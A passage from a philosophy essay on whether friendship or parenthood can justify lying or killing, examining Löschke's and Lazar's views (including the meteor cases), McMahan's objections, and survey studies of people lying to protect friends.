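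Löschke could give a better answer using claims he already accepts, although he does not. He accepts that a relationship can turn an optional act into a duty by strengthening a reason, as when a friend needs help moving house. If the threshold makes it permissible for Dave to hide the body, his friendship with Carl could then make it required, just as it makes helping Carl move required. The politician would have no such duty, because his appointments would never become permissible. Dave might still be excused from the duty if it demanded too much of him, and lying to a grieving family is much worse than spending a Sunday helping Carl move.

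On this version, the threshold can be the same for everybody. The delivery driver who saw the accident may help Carl if Dave may, but she doesn't have to, and Dave perhaps does. Friendship then changes the act from optional to required, which is the undisputed kind of deontic change, and nobody needs to show that Dave knows Carl in a way that no one else could. But this version gives up the claim that Löschke set out to explain, that a friend may do what a well-informed stranger may not. It also doesn't settle whether keeping one man out of prison is enough to justify anybody in doing this to his victim's family.

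## Diverting a meteor from one's daughter onto a stranger

Dave lies and hides a body for Carl's sake, but he never has to injure anyone. The constraint on killing is much harder to override, and most philosophers who believe in special duties to friends and relatives think those duties never override it. In a 2013 paper on war, Lazar argues that they sometimes do. His main example is a mother who can save her daughter from a falling meteor only by sending it towards a stranger, who will die instead. Lazar thinks she ought to do this, although it would be wrong to kill one stranger to save another.

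Lazar distinguishes a duty's stringency, which is how much it can require you to give up, from its gravity, which is how much it weighs against other moral considerations, including other people's rights. A promise to meet someone for lunch is not very stringent, since you may break it if you have a fever, and not very grave, since you may break it to take an injured cyclist to hospital. Hardly anyone denies that duties to our children are more stringent than duties to strangers. Lazar also claims, more controversially, that they are graver, so parents may sometimes make other people bear greater burdens for a child's sake, as well as bearing greater ones themselves.

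### How much harm a mother may do

Suppose a woman with a missile launcher sees a meteor falling towards a man she doesn't know. If she fires, she will save him, but the fragments will hit a bystander. Lazar thinks she should not fire if the bystander would die, because one person dies either way and she would be causing a death instead of failing to prevent one. If the fragments would only break the bystander's arm, she should fire. The greatest harm she may do to save one life is therefore somewhere between a broken arm and death. Lazar argues that this limit is higher if the person under the meteor is her daughter, because she must give her daughter's interests more weight than a stranger's, and abandoning her would be a betrayal as well as a failure to rescue.

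This comes very close to an agent-relative threshold. Threshold deontologists usually ask how much good must be at stake to justify a particular harm, whereas Lazar asks how much harm a particular good, saving one life, can justify. If the mother may save the girl by causing the bystander to lose a leg, and a passer-by may not, then the girl's life meets the threshold for the mother but not for the passer-by. *Authority and Harm*, a paper on whether orders can justify harming people, treats views like Lazar's as a distinct kind of lesser-evil justification. Anyone may act on the ordinary kind, in which preventing much greater harm to others overrides the victim's rights, but only people with the right relationship may act on Lazar's.

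Lazar's three meteor cases are meant to persuade people who accept all of this when only arms and legs are at stake but still think that no relationship can justify a killing.

### Three meteors

In each case, a woman has a single missile.

- **Five strangers or one stranger:** a meteor will kill five strangers unless she deflects it, in which case it will kill one.
- **Five strangers or her daughter:** one meteor is falling towards five strangers and another towards her daughter. She can deflect only one of them, and it will land harmlessly in a field.
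- **Her daughter or one stranger:** a meteor will kill her daughter unless she deflects it, in which case it will kill one stranger.

In the stronger version of Lazar's argument, the mother ought to save the five even though this kills the one, and she ought to save her daughter even though this leaves five people to die. If her reasons to save her daughter outweigh her reasons to save the five, which in turn outweigh her reasons not to kill the one, then her reasons to save her daughter also outweigh her reasons not to kill the one. So she ought to send the meteor towards the stranger. The weaker version has the same structure but claims only that she may save the five, may save her daughter instead of the five, and therefore may kill the stranger to save her daughter.

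Lazar illustrates the stronger version with invented numbers. The reason against each option has two parts, one for the lives lost and one for whether she would be killing or letting die, since killing is worse.

| Option | Lives lost | How she would be acting | Total against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one stranger | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Letting five strangers die | 5 × 100 | 5 × 110 | 1,050 |
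| Letting her daughter die | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |

She should choose the option with the lower total against it, so she should kill the one rather than let the five die, let the five die rather than let her daughter die, and kill the one rather than let her daughter die. If a stranger were in her daughter's place, the total against letting the stranger die would be only 210, and killing somebody to save the stranger would plainly be wrong. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from the 900 for how she would be acting. Lazar's model treats abandoning a daughter as just as bad a way to act as killing a stranger, which a defender of the common view would deny.

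Lazar says that the numbers are arbitrary, but adding reasons up causes trouble whatever numbers we choose. On his figures, the mother would have to let her daughter die to save six strangers, since six times 210 is 1,260. Few parents would accept that. We could raise the total against letting the daughter die to 2,200, so that she outweighs ten strangers, but then her mother ought to kill two strangers to save her, since the total against killing them is only 2,000. By the same arithmetic, a mother who ought to save her daughter rather than fifty strangers ought to kill ten strangers for her. Lazar claims only that a relationship can justify killing one person to save one. He could add that when many strangers are in danger, the mother may save her daughter but doesn't have to. That is sensible, but then the stronger argument works only because his example has so few strangers.

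Both of its premises are also disputed. Many philosophers think the woman may deflect the meteor from the five but doesn't have to, as with the runaway trolley. Helen Frowe argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018) that the woman ordinarily must deflect it, because doing so rescues people, and we have a duty to rescue others when that doesn't require too great a sacrifice. Lillehammer (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, defends the more common view that diverting the trolley is optional. Lazar and Graham later argued that lesser-evil killings are often optional, which makes it harder for Lazar to rely on the first premise.

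To show that the mother must save her daughter rather than the five, Lazar borrows an example from Simon Keller. If two meteors are about to destroy the only copies of your book and mine, and I save yours, I have been generous. If they are about to kill your son and mine, and I save yours, I have failed my son rather than been generous. This is a good reason to think that a parent's duty is more than self-interest. But the example has only one child on each side. A father who lets his son die to save five other children has done something terrible to his son, but it is much less clear that he has acted wrongly all things considered. Lazar admits that he has no conclusive argument here.

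### Missed appointments and saving oneself

The weaker argument avoids both disputes, since most people accept that the woman may save the five and that she may save her daughter. But even if someone may choose A over B, and B over C, it does not always follow that she may choose A over C. Lazar adapts an example from Frances Kamm in which a woman on her way to an appointment sees a child drowning. A rescue would be so dangerous that she has no duty to attempt it. She attempts it anyway and misses the appointment, which is obviously permissible. On another day, she sees a child in the same danger on her way to practise golf, and she goes on to the driving range. This is permissible too, though not admirable. It does not follow that she may miss an appointment to practise golf.

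Lazar replies that the golfer may leave the child because the rescue could kill her, not because she wants to play golf. She would be equally free to go home for a nap. When she has to choose between golf and the appointment, she is in no danger, so her permission to leave the child is irrelevant. In every meteor case, the mother stands to lose her daughter. If that loss is great enough that she need not save the five, and saving the five matters more than not killing the stranger, it also seems great enough that she may kill the stranger.

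He takes another objection more seriously. Suppose the woman can deflect two meteors, each falling towards five people, but doing so will kill two others. If she may kill one to save five, she may presumably kill two to save ten. Now suppose a third meteor is falling towards her, and she can save either herself or the ten. She may save herself. But if hers is the only meteor, she surely may not save herself by deflecting it towards two strangers. So she may let the ten die to save herself but may not kill the two, even though saving the ten matters more than not killing the two.

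Lazar's explanation is that a duty to die for the ten would turn her into a resource for other people, which is objectionable in itself. A duty not to kill the two would not do this, since they would have been fine if she had never been there. He therefore multiplies the strength of duties to help by a factor, M, when he asks how much they can demand of us, but not when he compares them with other duties. Duties not to harm keep their full strength in both cases.

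Lazar puts no value on M, but suppose it is a quarter and that dying counts as a loss of 800 to her. M reduces the strength of the duty to save the ten from 2,100 to 525, so she may save herself instead. The duty not to kill the two keeps its full strength of 2,000, so she may not kill them to save herself. Now suppose losing her daughter also counts as 800. M reduces the duty to save the five to about 260, so she may save her daughter instead. But the duty not to kill one stranger remains at 1,000, so she may not send the meteor towards him. On these numbers, both premises of the weaker argument are true but its conclusion is false.

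To rule this out, Lazar would need to know what M is, and he concedes he doesn't. He finds it plausible that nobody has to die for fewer than thousands of others, but suspects this may be selfishness and that twenty or thirty might be enough. He calls this way of saving the weaker argument incomplete at best.

One of his two fallback positions is that the mother may leave the five to die partly because losing her daughter would be terrible for her and partly because she owes her daughter protection. She has no such duty to herself, so the cases about saving herself are not parallel. This answers the objection, but it does not establish that she may kill. On the numbers above, she may kill the stranger only if her duty to her daughter adds more than 200 to her loss of 800, and someone who thinks she may not kill him will deny that it adds that much.

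His other fallback is for readers who already think a person may kill a bystander, as a side effect, to save her own life. If the mother would rather die than lose her daughter, losing her daughter is at least as bad for her as dying. So if she may send a meteor towards a stranger to save herself, she may do it to save her daughter. Some philosophers defend the permission this relies on. In *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, Jonathan Quong argues that people may sometimes harm or kill others who have done nothing to lose their rights. He starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's famous example of an innocent violinist who will die if you unplug him from your body, which most people think you may do. Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, replies that the violinist never had a right to stay plugged in, so the example cannot show that we may override rights.

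Even if Quong is right, this second fallback fits badly with the rest of Lazar's paper. It makes the mother's permission depend on how much she would suffer, but Lazar insists that treating duties to those we love as a form of self-interest is a serious mistake. It would also give a cold mother less right to save her daughter than a devoted one. And it would seldom permit someone to save a friend, since few people would rather die than lose one.

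### Killing in passing and using someone

Lazar's conclusion covers only some killings. He calls a killing eliminative if the killer gains nothing from the victim's death that she would not have had in the victim's absence, and opportunistic if she does. Diverting the meteor onto the stranger is eliminative, because without him there it would have hit the ground and the daughter would have been just as safe. But if the meteor would explode and kill the daughter unless it landed on somebody, the mother would be using the stranger to save her, and the killing would be opportunistic. Lazar thinks a relationship cannot justify killing one person opportunistically to save one other, and that for the same reason a father may not kill a stranger for organs to save his dying daughter.

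His way of adding up reasons can accommodate this limit if using someone is much worse than killing him as a side effect. Suppose, as a threshold deontologist might, that a surgeon may kill a patient for his organs only if this saves 1,000 strangers, who count for 210 each, or 210,000 in total. If one of the people she could save is her daughter, who counts for 1,100, she would need to save 996 people, including her daughter, instead of 1,000. A parent's duty could then settle whether to deflect a meteor but make almost no difference to whether she may kill someone for his organs. That would explain why the common view seems so obviously right about stolen kidneys, even if it is wrong about meteors.

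The distinction gives an odd result when applied to lies. Dave gains nothing from the widow's being there to deceive, since Carl would have been just as safe if Mustapha had had no family. The unfaithful husband keeps his marriage only because his wife is there and believes the lie. By Lazar's test, then, the friend who lies to her uses her, and Dave does not use the widow. Yet many more people would accept the lie to the wife. Lazar wrote about killing, and a single lie is so much less serious that a friend's need might justify even a lie that uses someone. But what friendship can justify clearly depends on more than whether the act uses its victim.

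### Choosing whom to help and whom to harm

In *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, Jeff McMahan raises several doubts about the argument. He sets aside the stronger version because it assumes that the woman must save the five, which he considers too controversial to build on. He grants that Lazar may have answered the golf example, but notes other cases in which permissions do not form a chain.

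One reason they might not is that some options are only roughly comparable. Suppose you can't decide between a job in Paris and one in Rome, and neither is better. If the Paris firm raises its salary by a hundred pounds, you may still be unable to decide. You may take the Rome job over the better-paid Paris one, and the original Paris job over the Rome one, but it would be silly to take the original Paris job over the better-paid one. If saving a daughter, saving five strangers and not killing one are only roughly comparable in this way, the weaker argument fails. This problem doesn't show up in Lazar's figures, because any two numbers are exactly comparable.

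McMahan's other doubt, which he takes from Kamm, is that reasons may interact. The fact that the girl is her daughter may count heavily when the woman is choosing whom to rescue and much less, or differently, when one option is to kill someone. If so, we can't carry its weight over from one choice to the other. McMahan mentions this only briefly, but it is a serious problem, because the weight given to the daughter's life comes entirely from a case in which nobody does any harm.

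Lange's *Other-Sacrificing Options* offers a test of how far partiality about helping extends to harming. Lange starts from the common belief that you may give a small benefit to someone close to you instead of a larger one to a stranger. For illustration, he supposes that you may give 1 unit of benefit to a close friend rather than 5 to a stranger, and perhaps 1 to a very close friend rather than 10 to a stranger. If the stranger's benefit is large enough, though, you must help the stranger. This permission depends on the difference in closeness, so if you can give 1 to one friend or 5 to an equally close friend, you ought to give the 5.

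Douglas Portmore describes common-sense morality as letting us give up our own greater good for someone else's lesser good, but not one other person's greater good for another's lesser good. Lange thinks this is false even among people we don't love, because it ignores people who have treated us badly. In his example, Ann's colleague Beth has recently been very mean to her for no good reason, and won't change even though Ann has tried to talk to her about it. Ann has time to help either Beth or Chloe, a new colleague she hardly knows, and her help would please Beth slightly more. Lange thinks Ann may help Chloe, but doesn't have to. He also suspects that we may favour our friends more than we may discount the interests of people who have treated us badly. For example, you may bring a new friend something for a mild headache rather than treat a neighbour's severe cold, but perhaps you shouldn't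 treat the neighbour's headache when you could cure the cold of someone who was nasty to you at a dinner party.

Lange counts preventing a loss as a benefit, so his view supports letting the mother save her daughter rather than the five. But he deliberately sets aside how a benefit or burden comes about, so his ratios don't determine whether she may kill. Extending them to harms creates a problem. Lange notes that if enmity keeps reducing the weight of someone's interests, it might eventually be permissible to let a bitter enemy suffer to give a stranger a slight benefit. He calls this conclusion repugnant and suggests that one way to avoid it is to hold that there are some burdens we may never let our enemies suffer. A theory of such permissions would then need constraints as well.

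The same problem arises in the meteor case. Suppose the mother would be diverting the meteor onto a colleague who has bullied her for years, rather than onto a stranger. Few people would think the bullying makes killing him any easier to justify, although it might well affect whether she lends him her car. If enmity counts when we distribute help but not when we kill, the same might be true of love. That would not prove Lazar wrong, since a duty to protect someone is a better reason to act than a grudge. But it supports McMahan's doubt that reasons carry the same weight when we kill as when we distribute help.

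### Moving a danger and creating one

McMahan's main objection would remain even if the argument were valid. In the meteor cases, the danger already exists and the woman only changes where it lands. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, compared the trolley with a hospital where doctors can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill another patient as a side effect. Most people think they may divert the trolley but not release the gas, although the numbers are the same and the doctors do not use the patient who dies as a means of saving the others. Thomson argued that someone who diverts the trolley is "arranging that something that will do harm anyway shall be better distributed", while the doctors create a new danger.

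If Thomson is right, a small change to the example alters the verdict. Suppose the only way to stop the meteor from hitting the five is to blow it up with a bomb that will also kill a bystander. McMahan thinks this would be wrong, and equally wrong if the meteor were falling towards the woman's child. Kamm (2024) raises a similar question about a flood or an unmanned missile heading for a large city. It might be permissible to redirect it towards a small country town, even if it would be wrong to save the city by killing people in some other way.

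Thomson's explanation may be a bigger problem for Lazar than McMahan allows. Killing one person rather than five distributes the harm better, but killing a stranger rather than one's daughter does not, except from the mother's point of view. Someone who accepts the explanation can therefore hold that the woman may redirect the meteor from the five but the mother may not redirect it from her daughter, even though the mother creates no new danger. Lazar can reply that the explanation is incomplete because it leaves out what the mother owes her daughter.

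Despite his objection, McMahan allows that a mother might be justified in killing a bystander as a side effect of saving her child, even if the child would not be justified in doing the same to save himself, because some relationships may give us stronger reasons than self-preservation does. But he thinks this is plausible, if at all, only for the closest relationships, and certainly not for neighbours. Friends fall somewhere in between. If the meteors were falling towards five strangers and your best friend, fewer people would be sure that you may save your friend, so Lazar's argument would start from a weaker premise.

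Of the earlier examples, the closest to diverting a meteor is Wolf's case of the mother who can hide her son from the police only if an innocent man goes to prison for his crime. The danger of prison already exists, and her silence only determines who suffers it. Yet nearly everyone thinks she would wrong the innocent man. Lazar can agree, because he thinks we have no duty to protect people we love from harm they deserve. He discusses Bruce Springsteen's song "Highway Patrolman", in which a policeman stops chasing his brother, who has killed a man in a fight, and lets him escape to Canada. Lazar finds this understandable but wrong, although he thinks someone who isn't a police officer may let a fugitive brother go.

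To test Lazar's view, we should therefore make the son innocent too. Suppose the police are sure to arrest one of two innocent young men, and the mother can save her son by hiding him. Many people would think she may. It is natural to say that she only protects her son and the police do the harm, which makes hiding him easier to justify than diverting the meteor. Hardly anyone would defend her if she planted evidence on the other man.

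Unlike the parent who diverts the meteor, Dave causes a new harm by leaving the widow without a body to bury or an answer to her questions, rather than turning Carl's prison sentence towards her. So even if Lazar is right about the meteor, his argument supports Dave much less than it seems to.

### Soldiers and their comrades

Lazar developed the argument because he thinks no realistic war can respect everybody's rights. A person is liable to be killed if he has lost his right not to be killed, for example by attacking somebody without justification. Lazar thinks many soldiers, even on the unjust side, do too little to lose that right, and that commanders usually can't tell which soldiers have lost it. If every killing in war had to respect rights, we would have to be pacifists. To avoid this, he looks for reasons strong enough to override rights, and finds some in what soldiers say. In a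 1944 survey, 568 American infantrymen who had fought in Sicily and North Africa were asked what kept them going. Their most common answer was wanting to get the job done, followed by solidarity with their group and thoughts of home and loved ones.

Lazar imagines a village without a government. When raiders attack with an innocent person tied to each horse, the villagers defend their families at some risk to these human shields. Later they appoint the best fighters to guard everyone. He thinks whatever justified each villager in fighting for his own family now justifies the guards in fighting for all of them. My duty to protect my wife doesn't normally give you a reason to protect her, but I can authorise you to act for me, as a creditor authorises a bailiff to collect a debt. On this view, an army carries out the duties that members of a community owe to the people they love.

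But the meteor cases justify killing only as a side effect, and soldiers usually mean to kill. Lazar addresses this by arguing that killing soldiers is less wrong than killing civilians. Soldiers are more likely to be liable to be killed, have usually chosen to some extent to face danger, are better able to defend themselves, and are less often killed to frighten others. He therefore thinks that duties to loved ones can justify some intentional killing of soldiers without justifying attacks on civilians.

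McMahan doubts that the argument covers much of what soldiers do. They kill by shooting and bombing, which creates new dangers instead of redirecting old ones. A soldier also hardly ever knows that killing a particular enemy is necessary to save someone as close to him as a child; at most he knows that it slightly reduces the risk. McMahan grants that a soldier may know he has to kill to save a comrade, and that the bonds between comrades can be extremely strong. But if the comrades are fighting a just war and the enemy is not, an enemy who threatens them is already liable to be killed, so their bond is not needed to justify killing him.

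If the comrades are fighting an unjust war against someone whose cause is just, McMahan gives four reasons why their bond can't justify killing him:

- They formed the bond by doing wrong together, which reduces or removes its moral importance.
- The comrade under attack is himself liable to be killed, and we have at most weak duties to protect people from harm to which they are liable.
- The enemy is not a bystander like the stranger in the meteor case. Killing him wrongs him and also prevents him from achieving a just aim.
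- They kill him intentionally, as a means of saving the comrade.

The point about the bond is weaker than it looks, since it doesn't cover two brothers who were conscripted into the same unit and loved each other long before the war. The point about liability depends on how many soldiers on the unjust side are liable, which is disputed. Lazar thinks that many are not, while McMahan thinks that more of them are. The other two points apply regardless of who the comrades are or how their bond began.

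In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar says McMahan draws an implausibly sharp line between killing intentionally and killing as a side effect. He thinks intention is one of several things that make a killing worse, along with recklessness, using the victim, and attacking someone vulnerable. Some intentional killings may therefore be no worse than deflecting a meteor onto a bystander, and he thinks killing a soldier who is not liable to be killed can be one of them. Since duties to loved ones can justify deflecting the meteor, they can justify that killing too, even when the victim is fighting on the just side.

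This reply explains how the extension is supposed to work but doesn't support its most important step. Lazar's arguments compare killing soldiers with killing civilians. They may show that shooting a soldier is less wrong than shooting a farmer, but not that it is as easy to justify as deflecting a meteor, which is one of the least objectionable ways to kill an innocent person. He also doesn't answer McMahan's point about creating a danger. He could treat creating a danger as another factor that makes a killing worse, but then shooting a soldier differs from deflecting the meteor in two respects, intention and the new danger, and the fact that the victim is a soldier has to make up for both. McMahan does not rule out that duties to loved ones strengthen the case for killing soldiers on the unjust side. He says only that he can't find the argument for this in Lazar's paper, and he doubts that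 any plausible argument could extend to killing soldiers on the just side.

### Weighing the daughter's life

Lazar and Löschke both think that a relationship can justify breaking a constraint. Lazar thinks the daughter's life has more weight for her mother than for anyone else, and that this extra weight can exceed the weight of the constraint. Löschke instead thinks that we weigh consequences against a constraint only when they amount to a moral catastrophe, and that a relationship matters because it lets us know whether someone deserves to suffer.

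The meteor case counts strongly against Löschke's explanation. A passer-by with the launcher could see as easily as the girl's mother that the girl doesn't deserve to die. If her undeserved death is bad enough to justify sending the meteor towards a stranger, the passer-by may do it too, and then anyone may kill one innocent person to save another. If it isn't, the mother may not do it either. Löschke could say that the passer-by hasn't experienced the girl's goodness at first hand, but it would be strange for the mother's right to save her to depend on whether the girl was kind. People who would let the mother but not the passer-by deflect the meteor make that distinction because the girl is the mother's daughter, which fits Lazar's explanation but not Löschke's.

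Weighing has a different weakness. Suppose that preventing your best friend's death counts for 995 and not killing a stranger counts for 1,000, so you may not send the meteor towards the stranger to save your friend. If the meteor would also destroy your friend's car, which counts for 10, the total rises to 1,005 and you may kill the stranger. That can't be right, because a car shouldn't decide whether somebody dies. Löschke's model can exclude the car, since losing it isn't part of a catastrophe. Lazar could also exclude it by applying his idea that duties limit which considerations we may take into account. But then he would no longer simply be adding up reasons, and he would have to explain why the constraint on killing excludes the car but not the fact that the girl is her mother's child.

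On either model, other parents can have the same permission as the mother. Lazar holds that she needn't count the five strangers' relationships with their own children, because those relationships give reasons only to the people in them. The stranger's father therefore has the same kind of reason as she does. If he has a launcher, he ought to send the meteor back towards her daughter, and if she has a second missile, she ought to divert the meteor again. Someone who believes in agent-relative permissions can accept that both parents act rightly in opposing each other, but then which child dies depends on which parent runs out of missiles first.

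## Testifying falsely for a friend who hit a pedestrian

Philosophers who argue about these cases often appeal to what most people would say. Löschke thinks many people would say you may lie to save your best friend's marriage, and Lazar builds his argument on judgments about meteor cases, which he expects most readers to share. Social scientists have tested claims of this kind, most famously with a story about a driver who hits a pedestrian and whose friend could lie for him in court.

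A close friend is driving you through a 20-mile-an-hour zone. He is doing at least 35 when he hits a pedestrian, and there are no other witnesses. His lawyer says he may escape serious consequences if you swear in court that he was doing only 20. In *Role Conflict and Personality*, Stouffer and Toby (1951) gave students a questionnaire about hypothetical situations of this kind. They found they could rank the students from those who mostly put personal ties first to those who mostly put impersonal duties first, and treated a consistent leaning either way as part of someone's personality.

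In the version that later researchers used, you say whether your friend has a definite right, some right or no right to expect you to testify to the lower speed. You then say what you think you would do, given your obligations as his friend and as a sworn witness.

The question of what your friend has a right to expect is about duty, because if he has a right to the lie, you owe it to him. The question of what you would do is about predicting your own behavior. Neither is about whether you may lie. Someone who thinks the lie would be optional and someone who thinks it would be a disgrace must both answer that the friend has no right to expect it. The story also has no stranger in it, so to find out whether friendship makes the difference, we would have to ask other people about a driver who had merely given them a lift.

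The lie is worse than the one in the marriage case because it is perjury, which Pericles refused to commit for a friend. It may also deprive the pedestrian of compensation.

### Answers from 31 countries

Fons Trompenaars, a Dutch management consultant, put the dilemma to employees of international companies. *Riding the Waves of Culture* (Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner 1997) reports the percentage of respondents in each country who were "universalists", meaning that they put the rule before the friend. For the car accident, the percentage ranges from 32% in Venezuela to 97% in Switzerland.

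They used two more of Stouffer and Toby's dilemmas. In one, you review restaurants for a newspaper, and a close friend has invested all her savings in a restaurant you think is no good. In the other, you are a doctor for an insurance company, and you have small doubts about the health of a friend who needs more insurance. The table gives the percentage of people in eight of the countries who put the rule first.

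| Country | Car accident | Restaurant review | Insurance doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |
| United States | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| United Kingdom | 91 | 58 | 60 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| France | 73 | 63 | 54 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| South Korea | 37 | 45 | 44 |

American and British respondents were much more willing to write a misleading review for a friend than to testify falsely for one who had injured a pedestrian. We would expect this if the threshold for breaking a rule rises with the seriousness of the wrong. But respondents in China and South Korea were slightly more willing to give the false testimony than to write the review.

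The most important distinction here is between people who say that a friend has no right to expect the lie and people who say that he has some right to it but that they would not tell it. The scoring counts both as universalists, so the 93 per cent of Americans may include many who think a friend has a real claim on them that the oath outweighs. These people would sympathise with Dave if he called the police and felt guilty about it, whereas people who think the friend has no claim might find his guilt puzzling. The scoring also counts a man as a universalist if he says that his friend has no right to the lie but that he would tell it anyway, so Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner's conclusion that two thirds of their Venezuelan respondents would lie does not follow.

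The sample is also a weakness, because it tells us more about office staff in multinational firms than about Venezuelans or the Swiss. The respondents worked for about 30 companies, including Heineken, Motorola and Shell, and about three quarters were managers. To make the countries easier to compare, the researchers wanted at least 100 people with similar jobs from each. With only 100 people, chance could easily move a percentage by five or ten points, so the gap between Germany's 87 and the Netherlands' 90 means little. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner describe their results as "just an illustration of what we are trying to say". Trompenaars's firm, THT Consulting, still uses the dilemma and advertises data from more than 70 countries, but the question on its website is only about the friend's right.

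A conversation from one of their workshops may be more useful than the percentages. Fiona, who was British, wanted to know how badly the pedestrian was hurt before she answered. Dominique, who was French, agreed that this mattered, because a friend who had badly hurt or killed someone would have an absolute right to her support. Fiona was amazed, because she thought a serious injury weakened the friend's claim. Both views have some basis, since a worse injury means a worse punishment for the friend but also gives the pedestrian or his family a stronger claim to the truth. Anyone weighing these considerations has to explain why one grows faster than the other.

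### Lying to the police for someone close

Psychologists have since compared lying for a friend with lying for a stranger, which the car story does not do. *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports ten studies with 2,847 people. Participants imagined seeing someone commit theft or sexual harassment. In one scenario, described by Medical Xpress (2019), they then imagined a police officer asking what they knew. Participants were more willing to lie for a relative or close friend than for a stranger, whom they wanted the authorities to punish.

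Baldwin, Berg and colleagues, in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, compared 361 Americans with 336 Japanese in 2024. Each participant named someone close or someone distant, imagined seeing that person commit a crime, and rated how likely they were to tell a police officer. The researchers reversed the scale, so one means very unlikely to lie and six means very likely. Americans averaged 4.51 for someone close and 3.45 for someone distant, while Japanese participants averaged 3.56 and 3.15. The scale's midpoint is 3.5, so on average Americans leaned toward lying for someone close, and Japanese participants were almost undecided.

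This reverses the order in the car dilemma, where 93 per cent of Americans and 68 per cent of Japanese put the rule first. One set of respondents consisted mostly of managers in the 1990s, and the other of people who do online tasks for about a dollar. An oath in court may also matter more to Americans than a question from a police officer. We can't infer from either result that Americans or Japanese have a settled view about lying for friends.

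Baldwin and colleagues think the Japanese participants cared no less about their friends than the Americans did, but cared more about harm to society. Japanese participants were more inclined than Americans to call reporting the offender loyal, while Americans were far more inclined to call keeping quiet loyal. In a later study, the difference between the countries disappeared when participants imagined being the victims themselves, which left society with less at stake.

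The researchers also tried to produce the difference between the two countries artificially by asking 941 Americans to imagine living in a colony on a planet called Zorp, where people made decisions in the interests of either themselves and their friends or the whole colony. Participants who imagined the second kind of colony were about a third of a point less likely to protect an offender, but the effect was as large for distant offenders as for close ones. The invented norm made participants more public-spirited without making them less partial, so it reproduced only part of the difference.

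Another study asked participants to describe in their own words what they would do if they saw someone close to them commit a crime. Americans were more likely than Japanese participants to support the offender, for example by warning him about the police or helping him escape. Japanese participants had almost eight times the odds Americans did of saying they would persuade him to put things right, perhaps by turning himself in. Many surveys leave that option out, so people who would choose it have to say they would either lie or inform on him.

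According to Baldwin and colleagues, more than 25 earlier American experiments with nearly 9,000 participants show that people protect those they love, and the effect is largest for severe crimes. This may not count against Löschke and Koltonski, who both think that a friend's claim to help fails when his crime is bad enough. The effect is the difference between how willing people are to protect those close to them and how willing they are to protect strangers, and it may grow because people turn in strangers more readily when the crime is serious. The crimes studied were also thefts and sexual offences, not murders.

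All these answers are people's predictions of what they would do. In the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, Warren notes that nobody yet knows whether people behave this way when a real officer asks, and that Weidman and colleagues suspect their participants underestimated how readily they would lie. There is some evidence of actual behaviour, though it comes from children. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children*, five-year-olds watched puppets steal either one or nine of somebody's ten gemstones. They told on their own group's puppets about as often as on the other group's after the small theft, but less often after the large one. The study tested loyalty to a group of puppets, which is very different from friendship.

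### Would and should

People can predict that they would lie and still think it wrong, so Soter and colleagues asked about the two separately in *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021). In four experiments with about 2,000 people, participants thought they morally ought to protect someone close to them more than someone distant, and they expected to protect the close person a good deal more than they thought they should.

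So people seem to think that a relationship affects what is right, not just what is forgivable. That gives some support to Löschke and Lazar, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a wrong act has become permissible or required. On a scale from one (report the offender) to six (protect the offender), a woman might answer two for a stranger and three for her brother. She gives some weight to the relationship but still thinks she ought to tell the police. Friendship makes lying permissible only if it matters enough that lying is no longer wrong, and a scale that runs from reporting to protecting has no obvious place for "you may do either".

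People predict that they would lie for the friend but don't think they should, which fits most directly with the view that the lie is wrong but understandable. Someone who thought the lie permissible could give the same answers only by taking "should" to mean what would be best. In that sense, many of us think we should visit our grandparents more often, without thinking it wrong each time we stay home. Participants who read "should" this way might believe that reporting a friend is admirable but lying for him is allowed.

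The view that friendship requires the lie even though morality forbids it is harder to rule out. Michael Smith reads Dave's situation roughly this way, and a participant who agreed with him would say that morally she shouldn't lie but that she would lie anyway. The Americans who thought silence was loyal may have had something like this in mind. But a person can see that an act is loyal without feeling bound to do it, and a participant who expected to be too weak to report her brother would give the same two answers.

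These results count against the claim that people find it plainly permissible to lie for a friend who has stolen something or harassed someone. They count much less against Löschke's claim about the marriage, since that case involves no crime or police. Even in Switzerland and the United States, about a third of respondents favoured the friend with the bad restaurant.

A better experiment would ask half the participants about a friend and the other half about a stranger in the same trouble, and let them call the lie forbidden, optional or required. It could ask separately how much they would blame the liar and whether the friend could fairly complain about a refusal. Anyone who said that the lie was forbidden and that the friend could complain would hold the third view, so the researchers would not have to infer it.

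### Blaming a friend

Closeness also affects how people judge the friend's own offence. *When the Ones We Love Misbehave*, by Forbes and Stellar, reports four studies using hypothetical wrongs, remembered ones, a record of daily life, and newly learned misdeeds. Participants judged offenders they were close to more leniently than strangers or acquaintances and had less desire to punish or criticise them, but felt worse about themselves. Moisuc and Brauer (2019) cite similar findings from other researchers, including one that people close to the perpetrator saw a situation involving sexual violence as less of a problem.

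Tepe and Faber's *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,170 people. Participants wanted the authorities to punish offenders less when they were close to them, but they were more willing to punish and confront those offenders themselves. The effect grew with closeness. Forbes and Stellar found less desire to criticise close offenders, so the two papers disagree about whether people are more lenient with friends in private. Tepe and Faber's result fits Duncan's view that a friend has standing to raise faults that are none of a stranger's business. It also suggests that people who shield a friend from the police may still think he did something wrong.

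Both papers measure blame for the person who committed the offence, not for the friend who lies about it, so neither directly shows whether the lie is excusable. They are more relevant to Löschke's theory, which relies on friends being able to judge what someone deserves. People do judge that their friends deserve less punishment. But if closeness also makes a wrong look like less of a problem, some of that leniency is probably bias, and the surveys can't distinguish it from leniency based on knowledge of a friend's character.

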